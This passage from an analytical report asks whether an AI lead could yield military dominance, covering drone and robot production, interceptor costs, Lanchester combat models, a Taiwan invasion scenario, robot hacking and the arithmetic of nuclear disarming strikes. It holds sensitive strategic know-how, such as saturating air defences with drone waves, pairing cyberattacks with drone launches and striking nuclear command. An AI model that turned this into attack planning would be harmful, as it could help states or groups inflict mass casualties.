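| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
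| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |

They treat increases of 1.4 to 2.2 times as the most comparable. Output of four-legged robots, for example, now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of about 5 to 7 months. For drones, wheeled robots and arms, they estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

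Synthetic rubber production grew much faster than this range because it started from almost nothing, and the industry still took four years to build, even with enormous government funding. The figure for first-person-view drones looks too low, because the same report describes production growing from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year, and Russian plans for 2026 imply much faster growth. A boom in capable robots might attract more money than any of these cases did, but wartime governments could also order factories to change what they made.

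To estimate robot production at the end of 2030, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They then compare the growth implied by the historical cases with the growth that factories and parts would allow. All figures are annual rates of production.

| Type | From the historical cases | Achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
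| Four-legged robots | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimates for humanoids and four-legged robots fall once factories and parts are counted, because companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Drone production can expand sooner because it doesn't need purpose-built factories. At 300 to 500 million drones a year, the world would make its first billion in two to just over three years, so Aschenbrenner's "billions of drones" are not physically absurd. But that rate covers the whole world and includes toys and camera drones, so a single country's output of weapons would be much smaller.

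### Ukrainian and Russian output

Ukraine and Russia probably give the best indication of how quickly a country can expand drone production under pressure. Most of their drones are *first-person-view* (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone's camera.

Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council said in January 2026 that more than 160 companies in the country could together make over 8 million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Actual output seems to be lower. TechRadar's *'More than any other country in the world'* (2026) reports independent analysts' estimates of about 4 million drones in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gives a higher figure for 2026 of 8 to 9 million FPV drones in UA.News' *Ukraine could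 produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). A lack of money probably explains part of the gap between capacity and output, since a deputy defence minister told NATO lawmakers that Ukraine could make 20 million a year if its allies committed enough resources.

The widely quoted figure of 370 percent growth in Ukraine's drone production is incorrect. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is an increase of about 270 percent in government purchases rather than production.

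*Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* reports that Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. Lenta.ru's *Киев узнал о планах России произвести миллионы FPV-дронов* (2026) reports a Ukrainian estimate that this is 3 million more than Russia made in 2025. If so, Russian output would grow about 1.7-fold in a year, a rate at which it doubles roughly every 16 months. These figures are Ukraine's estimates of its enemy's plan, so the real growth could be quite different.

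Long-range drones are much larger and harder to make. Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 is 3.5 metres long and carries a warhead of at least 50 kilograms. Russia makes about 10,000 long-range drones a month, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026). This total includes unarmed decoys, about 4,000 jet-powered drones and about 2,000 of the older Geran-2. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives a lower estimate of 2,000 jet-powered drones a month. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

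Even under wartime pressure, some of this expansion has been slow. Russia took about two and a half years to go from testing jet drones to producing 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. An analyst quoted in LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026) doubts that Russia can exceed 200 attack drones a day by the end of 2026, because new workshops are still unfinished despite round-the-clock construction. Leaked documents described in Vivdych's *Russia's secret drone math* (2026) suggest that a carbon-fibre plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year, but only by 2029.

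### American orders

The Pentagon started its Drone Dominance programme in December 2025 and planned to spend $1 billion on cheap drones (Military Times, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, 2026). Companies compete in test rounds called Gauntlets, and the best performers receive the largest orders. The programme aims to buy more than 200,000 drones by 2027 (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). Ukraine would make that many in about two weeks, even at the analysts' lower estimate of its output.

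The first round ran into a shortage of parts. The Pentagon wanted half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months, the 11 companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker, and only three had finished. In *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) attributes the delay to a lack of motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and sensors that comply with an American law against Chinese components. Officials knew about the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade suppliers to expand.

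In September 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would buy about 60,000 more drones in a second round of orders. The round is worth $300 million, according to Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions*, or about $5,000 a drone. The largest orders went to Neros, for 14,000 drones, and Perennial Autonomy, for 8,000. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, founded Perennial. The second round's total is almost three times the number on the first round's tracker, so the delivery schedule will be a good test of whether American suppliers have expanded.

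### China's share of the parts

Public estimates of how many drones China could make are poor. TechRadar gives about 2 million a year, most of them civilian drones for beginners. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's total of 16 million worldwide in 2025, because Ukraine and Russia together account for only about half of that and China dominates the civilian market.

China's parts supply is a better guide to its capacity. Roblin notes that Ukraine and Russia both build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese components, so Chinese suppliers already support much of the production on both sides of the largest drone war so far.

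Ukraine has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese drone parts. The share of its imported drone parts coming directly from China fell from nearly 90 percent at the start of 2024 to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026, according to AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*. But some parts it now imports from Poland and the Czech Republic were probably made in China, and Ukrainian companies still get most of their magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells from China. An executive at TAF Industries, a large manufacturer, estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 percent and cut output by a similar amount.

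Thermal sensors, which let a drone see at night, are among the hardest parts to replace. Europe makes about 600,000 a year, while Ukraine needs about 4 million, according to UA.News' *China’s share of direct drone parts supplies falls to 28%* (2026). In April 2026 the European Commission let Ukraine use an EU loan to buy drones in which parts from outside the approved countries make up more than 35 percent of the value. The Commission accepted that Ukrainian and European manufacturers could not supply enough in time, according to CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance*.

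This dependence on Chinese parts could keep a lead in AI from quickly becoming a lead in weapons. Epoch AI counts the parts available worldwide, but a country at war with China could use only those that it and its allies make. The world has plenty of batteries, yet American drone companies run short because they cannot use Chinese ones. Robot makers have much the same problem, since robot joints also need motors and magnets. Even if the United States developed far better AI than China, it would still need years to replace Chinese suppliers, and China could cut off exports as soon as it felt threatened.

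### Explosives and chips

Armed drones also need explosives, which forecasts of robot production tend to leave out. Russia's plan for 2026 includes 7.8 million drone warheads. If each contained one kilogram of explosive, they would need 7,800 tonnes, about as much as 780,000 large artillery shells. A country that makes millions of shells a year could easily supply that. Arming 300 million drones in the same way would take 300,000 tonnes, and explosives might then run out before motors or propellers did. Western countries would have particular trouble. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and ordered a new plant only in 2024.

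Ordinary FPV drones can use cheap, older chips. The drones that Amodei imagines, with powerful AI on board, would need far better chips, which are made in a small number of advanced factories and are also in demand for data centres. A military could use fewer of these chips by running the AI elsewhere and sending instructions to the drones by radio, but an enemy could jam the signal.

### What AI could speed up

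AI could probably help most with design. Denain and Rivière point out that better software has often made up for limited hardware, as when the robotics company Physical Intelligence performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A robot that works well with simple hands needs fewer reducers, so better AI could let manufacturers build more humanoids from the same supply of parts.

AI could also reduce physical testing by ruling out bad designs in simulation, though real drones would still need to be tested in real weather. But human engineers already improve drones quickly. In the Pentagon's first round of tests, early in 2026, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second round, in which operators flew 1,858 sorties, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres.

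AI could also help with pilot training. The US Army had fielded 10,000 small drones by September 2026 and was distributing 30,000 more, but did not have enough trained pilots, according to MeriTalk's *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones* (2026). Neros says its drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, which should make pilots easier to train. In factories, AI could schedule work and spot defects, as well as give workers the real-time advice that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

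AI planning would do much less to shorten construction. If a Western robot factory takes 24 months to build, including six months of planning, it would still take 18 months if AI did all the planning instantly. Converting a car plant instead of building a new factory would save 14 to 18 months, even without AI. Better planning also cannot make builders, machine-tool suppliers or chemical plants work much faster than their equipment and workers allow.

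Replacing foreign suppliers is slow even with strong incentives. AP reports that Vyriy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, took three years to go from relying on China for nearly 90 percent of its components to making 70 to 80 percent of them in Ukraine. Companies can redesign a domestically made part within days, while changes can take months through a foreign supplier. A country that uses AI to design drones quickly but relies on foreign parts would therefore lose much of that speed.

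## What large numbers of robots change in combat

If a country overcomes these limits and builds far more drones and robots than its rival, how much they help in a war depends on how many can fight at once and how cheaply the rival can stop them. Armies have done enormous damage with very large numbers of cheap drones in Ukraine and the Middle East, but none has used them to win quickly.

### When numbers beat quality

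In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a simple model of a battle in which each side aims at the other's fighters. Let *R* and *G* be the numbers of red and green fighters, and let *r* and *g* be how many enemies each one destroys per unit of time. Then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

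rR² − gG² = constant

Under *Lanchester's square law*, a side's fighting strength is the quality of its fighters times the square of their number, and the side that starts with more strength wins.

Under Lanchester's square law, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant as they fight. If 300 drones meet 100 of equal quality, that difference is 300² − 100² = 80,000. When the smaller side has none left, the larger side has √80,000, or about 283, so it has lost 17 drones and destroyed 100. The law squares the numbers because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire across more targets. With a third as many drones, the smaller side would need each of its own to be nine times as effective to break even.

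Under the law, a force also does better when it fights together. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the example of 200 red units facing 100 green units that are each three times as good. If they all fight at once, red wins with 100 units left. If green can fight the reds one group of 100 at a time, green wins both battles and has about 58 units left.

### Where the square law fails

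Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can find and hit an enemy at any moment, but real forces hide and spread out. When a side has to fire into an area because it cannot see its targets, its fighting strength rises only in proportion to its numbers. Three times as many drones would then offset a threefold enemy advantage in quality, rather than the ninefold advantage they would offset under the square law.

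A large force may also be unable to use all its weapons at once, while a small, capable force facing it never runs short of targets. If 100 defenders are each 50 times as effective as each of 1,000 attackers, the attackers win under the square law with about 707 left. In a variant that MacKay proposes for such lopsided fights, about 82 attackers remain when half the defenders have been lost, and the defenders go on to win.

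Past battles fit the square law poorly. MacKay reports an analysis of various battles in which fighting strength rose with numbers to the power of only about 0.7. At that rate, a force three times as large would only match an enemy whose units were about twice as good. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), which proposes a rival model, finds that the standard equations often fit losses at Kursk and Iwo Jima worse than a simple average would. MacKay suspects that good records mostly describe a series of small engagements, which would make them a poor test of the law for a single large one. But the best-fitting exponents vary so much between battles that the model is of little use for predicting the next one.

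Weapon range can matter as much as numbers or quality. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates one swarm defending against another. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the attacking swarm was in effect 10 to 100 times larger. This result applies only to the flight rules and weapons in the simulation.

Many drones also destroy themselves when they hit, which Lanchester did not have in mind. For these drones, the outcome depends mostly on how many the defender can stop in each wave. If a city can stop 50 at once, a wave of 60 gets 10 through and a wave of 120 gets 70 through, so doubling the attack multiplies the hits by seven. In waves of up to 50, extra drones only use up the defender's ammunition.

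### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

The *cost-exchange ratio* compares what a defender spends to stop an attacking weapon with what the attacker paid for it. Iran's Shahed drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, according to El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone*, and Gulf states have fired hundreds of Patriot missiles at them. These states have also sent F-16 fighters armed with air-to-air missiles, according to Chakraborty's *What Iran's drone blitz says about the future of warfare*. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's Drones Cost a Fraction of the U.S. Weapons Shooting Them Down* presents the United States' Coyote interceptor drone as a cheaper option. Ukraine's interceptors are much cheaper still, according to Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026).

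| Interceptor | Price of one | Compared with a $35,000 drone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | About $4 million | 114 times | El Cronista |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | About $485,000 | 14 times | Chakraborty |
| Coyote drone | $126,500 | 3.6 times | The Spokesman-Review |
| Griffen jet interceptor, Ukraine | Under $10,000 | Under 0.3 times | Delo.ua |
| Sting drone, Ukraine | About $2,500 | 0.07 times | Delo.ua |

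These prices leave out missed shots, radars, crews and flying time, and an F-16 costs over $25,000 an hour to fly. In a hypothetical example from Delo.ua, a unit fires two $10,000 interceptors for each drone it destroys and spends another $4,000 per kill on everything else, for a total of $24,000. That is still less than most estimates of what a Shahed costs. In Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses*, the Sting's maker claims a 90 percent success rate and a price as low as $1,400, but the company is trying to sell the drone abroad.

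Defenders may run out of interceptors before they run out of money. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 1,422 drones detected over the United Arab Emirates between 1 and 8 March 2026. Lockheed Martin delivered a record 620 of the newest Patriot missiles in 2025. Firing two of these missiles at each drone would have used, in eight days, more than four and a half years of production at that rate. The Emirates reported stopping over 90 percent of the drones, but they and their neighbours relied heavily on fighter aircraft for drone defence. By late March, Bahrain may have used as much as 87 percent of its Patriot missiles.

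The ratio can change within months. Ukraine began using cheap interceptor drones on a large scale in the spring of 2026, after which Russia's attacks declined (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). Russia then switched to jet-powered Shaheds, which leave defenders less time to react. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. In October, Ukraine shot down 89 percent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 percent of jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).

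By the last week of November, Ukraine's interception rate for jet Shaheds had risen to 77 percent, which cut the share getting through by about a third, from 34 to 23 percent. But Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, counts 255 jets that Ukraine failed to stop that week, compared with about 70 other drones. All these figures come from the Ukrainian military, and a drone that escapes interception may still miss its target.

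A defender can also sensibly spend more than the attacker. Delo.ua calculates that if a hit would do $2 million of damage, cutting the chance of a hit from 20 to 15 percent is worth up to $100,000 per attack. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that the defender should mainly try to stop the launches. "You cannot sit and play catch indefinitely," he says in The Irish Times' *'It's not sustainable'* (2026). But attacking launch sites and factories is easier against Iran than against a nuclear power.

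Cheap attacking robots therefore have an advantage mainly over defenders who bought expensive interceptors. An industrial lead would help a country defend itself as well as attack, since the factories that make attacking robots could also make $10,000 interceptors. A country is in the worst position if it has expensive missiles and cannot quickly make cheap ones, as is true of several rich countries today.

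### What drones have done in Ukraine

Small drones now cause much of the losses at the front in Ukraine. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research centre, attributed 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to them. The Ukrainian member of parliament Roman Kostenko put their share of casualties on both sides at about 70 percent. Both figures are estimates, and it is often unclear which weapon to credit when a mine stops a vehicle and a drone then destroys it.

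Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their targets, so an army needs between 2.5 and 5 drones, on average, for every hit. A hit often fails to destroy an armoured vehicle. The drones are still worth using because they are cheap and soldiers on foot have little protection from them.

Defenders are much worse at shooting down small drones than large ones. Ukraine neutralised over 43,000 small front-line drones in October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). If Russia used anything like the 600,000 FPV drones a month it planned to make, Ukraine stopped only about 7 percent of them.

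Jamming has stopped many more drones by drowning out the radio link to the pilot, usually in the last few hundred metres of flight, when the signal is weakest. Both armies have responded with drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect. The fibre adds weight, can snag on trees and makes sharp turns risky, but it lets pilots fly into buildings and behind hills where radio fails.

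The other way to counter jamming is to let the drone steer itself over the final stretch. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine does this with models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on chips about one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. They take this as evidence that militarily useful AI does not depend on the most advanced models. They are clearly right about homing in on a vehicle, but the drones Amodei imagines would have to choose their own targets and adapt to the enemy's tactics, which is much harder than anything these small models do.

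Large numbers of drones have not restored movement to the front in Ukraine. In 2025 both armies used millions of them, and Russia captured less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory. Drones have so far helped defenders more, because attackers have to leave cover under constant observation while defenders can stay hidden. Attackers now often move in groups of two or three, which are hard to spot but too weak to exploit a gap in the line.

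### Precise mass and its critics

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that war had entered an age of "precise mass". Armies once had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones. Cheap electronics, commercial manufacturing and AI now let great powers, poorer states and militias have accurate weapons in large numbers. Horowitz still expects armies to need expensive weapons for some tasks.

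Others see drones as a useful addition to artillery and infantry. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that loss rates in Ukraine were much like those of the world wars, and that troops who dug in, spread out and coordinated their weapons still survived. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone unit in Ukraine, wrote in 2025 that 43 percent of his unit's sorties hit their targets. He added that another weapon had already hit many of those targets, and that a mortar could often have had the same effect for less money.

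Biddle wrote before FPV drones dominated the front, and casualty estimates since then favour Horowitz. But Horowitz's argument is about how armies will have to equip themselves, and a long stalemate is still possible if both sides equip themselves that way. Ukraine is also weak evidence about the war Aschenbrenner describes, in which only one side has drones in overwhelming numbers. In such a war, the weaker side would have far fewer drones to stop an advance and far fewer interceptors to protect its troops.

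### From production to victory

FPV drones have a range of perhaps 10 to 20 kilometres, so somebody has to bring them close to the enemy. A million of them, at 5 kilograms each when packed, weigh 5,000 tonnes, which a single cargo ship could carry. The last stretch by road is the difficult part, because enemy drones can reach the trucks. Longer-range drones avoid this problem but cost much more and carry more fuel relative to their explosives.

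Walking robots need a lot of power. At the 1,000 watts per robot that Binder assumes, 10,000 humanoids working day and night would use 240 megawatt-hours a day. Generating that would take roughly 65,000 litres of diesel, about two large tanker trucks' worth. An army could manage that, but a million robots would need 200 tankers a day, plus somewhere safe to recharge.

Both the enemy and outsiders can interfere with robots through their communications. Many drones and their crews depend on Starlink, the satellite network run by the American company SpaceX. In November 2026 Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that SpaceX had restricted Starlink's use in occupied parts of Ukraine, but that he did not know who had made the political decision (UA.News, *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones*, 2026).

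If each drone needs a pilot, 10,000 drones in the air need 10,000 pilots. A commander who wants to fly more drones than there are pilots has to let the drones coordinate themselves, including when jamming cuts them off from one another. *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025) quotes the analyst Paul Scharre, who considered swarming across an entire battlefield "likely decades away, if at all". Scharre wrote this before today's AI agents existed, so his estimate may be too cautious. But agents that coordinate well in a data centre have fast, reliable connections, which drones in combat often lack.

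Holding territory may be the hardest task to automate. Drones can make it deadly to enter an area, but an occupier also has to search buildings, guard roads and control people who may resist. In 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, so machines can sometimes take a position. Running a hostile city would require soldiers, or humanoid robots far more capable than the slow ones now on sale.

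The war with Iran shows that military superiority does not always bring control. The war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States quickly dominated Iran's skies. By 16 October the Pentagon had spent at least $47.1 billion, including about $29 billion to replace munitions. El Cronista reports that in November Donald Trump called Iran "effectively over" militarily, but that there was still no deal to end the war. The United States did not try to occupy Iran, and an army of capable robots might have made occupation cheaper.

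### Crossing the Taiwan Strait

China could launch long-range drones at Taiwan from its own coast, close to the factories that make them. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, well within a Shahed's range. Waves of cheap drones could use up Taiwan's interceptors before more expensive missiles arrived. China would also benefit from its dominance in drone parts.

An older simulation by the RAND Corporation shows how numbers could decide the air battle. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* reports that American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones, yet China won many of the runs. Chinese missiles had damaged so many airbases that China flew 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day. Under the square law, a 3.7-to-1 advantage in numbers offsets a quality advantage of about 13.7 to 1. China gained its numerical advantage by keeping enemy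 aircraft on the ground, without building more of its own.

To conquer Taiwan, however, China would have to carry an army across the strait in ships, which are large, slow and hard to hide. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, used explosive drone boats and missiles to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, as head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion.

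A landing force also arrives in pieces, which the square law punishes heavily. Suppose China has 300 units to land against 150 defenders of equal quality:

| How the attackers arrive | Result |
|---|---|
| All 300 at once | Attackers win with about 260 left |
| Three waves of 100 | Attackers win with about 87 left |
| Three waves of 100, each losing a third at sea | Defenders win with about 96 left |

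The defenders' drones can therefore reverse the result by sinking a third of each wave, rather than the whole fleet. Real landings are much less orderly, and defenders under bombardment could not always gather their full strength against each wave, but fighting an enemy one part at a time is still an advantage.

The defenders' main weakness is supply. Ukraine receives parts and ammunition by road and rail, while China could blockade Taiwan. Small drones made in America would help only if they were on the island before the war began. China might also use drones to enforce a blockade for months and never attempt a landing, in which case the hellscape would have few targets.

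AI that recognises ships would help both sides, because a ship on open water is easier to pick out than a soldier in a forest. Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese dataset for training AI to find the radars and missile systems on American and allied destroyers. A model trained on such data could help Chinese drones attack a relief fleet even under heavy jamming.

A crossing might succeed or fail within days or weeks. Factories that double their output every year would make little difference in that time, so a country would benefit from a lead in production mostly if it had already built and delivered the weapons. The United States would also have to move its weapons across the Pacific, while China would not.

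### Combining cyber operations with robots

Cyber operations against infrastructure tend to have brief effects, and drones have trouble getting past working defences. Each could compensate for the other's weakness. Russia launched about 273 long-range drones a day at Ukraine in the last week of November, and Ukraine stopped 83 percent of them, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. About 46 a day got through. If an attack on radar or command networks cut the interception rate to 40 percent for one night, about 164 would get through, roughly three and a half times the usual number. At that rate, an attacker who had saved up ten days' worth of drones could get more than 1,600 through.

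Drones could also prolong a power outage. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, crews restored power by hand, which they could not have done if drones had been attacking the substations and roads. Delo.ua reports that in October 2026 a jet-powered drone damaged electrical equipment and started a fire at a power distribution site in eastern Ukraine. Explosives would cause most of the lasting damage in such a campaign, though, and the cyber operation would mainly help the drones reach their targets.

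The combination also depends on the cyber operation taking effect on time. If an attacker launches 2,700 drones on the night the radars are supposed to fail and the radars are still working, it has wasted much of its stockpile. It could wait to launch until it confirms that the radars are down, but slow drones take hours to fly several hundred kilometres, and the defenders might restore the network before the drones arrive.

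### Breaking into robots

Robots run on computers, so an enemy can try to hack them. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) examined Unitree's G1 humanoid and found basic flaws in its encryption. The robot also kept permanent connections to outside servers and sent them sound, images and other data without notifying the owner. He then ran an AI agent on the robot that mapped the manufacturer's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security. He acknowledges that there had been no major public case of an attack on humanoids.

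Military robots should be better protected than cheap commercial ones, but mass production makes any remaining flaw more serious because robots with the same software share the same vulnerabilities. An enemy who reached the system that sends them updates might disable the whole fleet at once. An army of people has no comparable weakness. As AI gets better at finding flaws, this weakness becomes more dangerous for the side with worse AI, so the side with better AI might defeat a larger robot army.

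An army could protect its robots by cutting their outside connections or by giving different units different software. But a drone that accepts no messages cannot receive new orders or use what other drones have detected, and separate software for each unit requires more testing and slows improvements. The tightly coordinated swarm in Amodei's argument would need constant communication, which would leave it more exposed to jamming and intrusion than simpler drones that each follow their last instructions.

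## Whether cyberattacks and robots could disarm a nuclear power

A country with far more robots than its rival would still have to fear the rival's nuclear weapons. To remove that threat, it would have to destroy or block almost all of those weapons at once, including those on submarines at sea. As far as is publicly known, no state can do this to Russia, China or the United States. AI could make it easier, but many of the countermeasures are simple and cost much less than the systems they defeat. A more immediate danger is that a state might fire its weapons because it fears losing them.

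### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield. James Fearon, a political scientist, gives the example of North Korea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a minuscule economy by comparison, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and says war between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

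Fearon thinks that better AI could help a state seize territory that a nuclear-armed rival considers marginal, even without disarming that rival, because few governments would risk their cities over a remote island. Marching on the rival's capital would still risk nuclear retaliation.

States hide some of their nuclear weapons on submarines, which can stay hidden for months at a time, and on mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles between hiding places. Silos are easy to find, but they are built of concrete and steel, so an attacker must land a warhead very close to each one, and the owner may fire the missiles before the warheads arrive. Buried bunkers, command aircraft and duplicate radio links are meant to ensure that a launch order gets through. The United States has silos, bombers and submarines, Britain has only submarines, and Russia and China have all three plus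 mobile launchers.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive advances in AI. Experts disagree about how many weapons must survive to deter an attack. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. He said the "damage limitation" school, which has long influenced American policy, replies that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a state that expects to lose fewer can make more credible threats.

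The second school has a point about bargaining in a crisis. But Aschenbrenner makes a much stronger claim in *Situational Awareness*, that the leader could obliterate a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". That would require destroying every one of the rival's missile submarines, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

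Suppose a state has 100 launchers, each hidden independently of the others, and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*. On average 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
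| 99.95% | 0.05 | 95% |

Destroying 95 percent of the launchers would be a remarkable military success, but the attacker would still almost certainly face retaliation. Even if the attacker destroyed 99 percent, retaliation would be more likely than not.

The attacker's chances are much better if few weapons are hidden. Suppose a state has only six submarines at sea and all its other nuclear weapons are in known locations. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each submarine has a 94 percent chance of destroying all six. Hiding more submarines and launchers is therefore one of the most effective defenses for a state that fears such an attack.

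These figures assume that the launchers survive or fail independently, but they all depend on receiving an order to fire. Suppose the attacker destroys 95 percent of the launchers, and there is also an 80 percent chance that a cyberattack permanently prevents the survivors from firing. The chance of no retaliation is then

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.006 ≈ 80%

On average one launcher still fires, just as when the attacker destroys 99 percent of them and command keeps working. But command is a very attractive target because the surviving launchers now mostly fail together, which raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation altogether from 37 to 80 percent.

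A shared failure can also ruin the attack. Suppose the attacker's whole detection system has a 5 percent chance of being useless because of an unnoticed fault, and otherwise works perfectly. The average number of surviving launchers is again five, but the attacker has a 95 percent chance of facing none and a 5 percent chance of facing all 100.

The attacker has no good way to find out which of these situations it is in. It can test its missiles and practise following single submarines, but it cannot rehearse a simultaneous strike on every weapon. Malware for a command network is as hard to test in advance as malware for a power grid, and secrecy makes it even harder to build an accurate copy of the network for practice. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success, because the operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps and happen only once.

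### The debate before AI

People were arguing about disarming strikes long before modern AI. In "The End of MAD?" (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and concluded that it could succeed. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* summarises a calculation by Lieber and Press, who counted 799 points to hit and estimated that this would take 2,890 warheads, or between three and four for each point. They assumed that Russia was at a low level of alert, with its mobile launchers parked in their garrisons. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would arrive within minutes, while Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond.

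Pimpale finds the approach plausible but points out that the American air force and navy would have to coordinate for months without a leak. The United States would also have to ready three-quarters of its bombers without Russia noticing. Russia has since rebuilt much of its early-warning system. In 2025 the United States had about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed, well short of 2,890, though it had more in storage.

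The Cold War provides some evidence that hidden weapons can become vulnerable for a time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but it eventually built quieter submarines and changed how it used them. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate missiles were making nuclear forces vulnerable again. It is unclear whether AI could increase this vulnerability faster than the other side could reduce it.

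### Disabling nuclear command

Before a country can fire a missile in response to an attack, sensors have to detect it, leaders have to receive the warning and decide what to do, and crews have to receive and carry out the order. Disrupting any of these steps might delay the response.

A state could lose its missile silos if it delayed its response even briefly. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach even distant inland targets in about 10 minutes. He guesses that killing the country's leaders would add roughly another 10 minutes to the response while authority passed to someone else.

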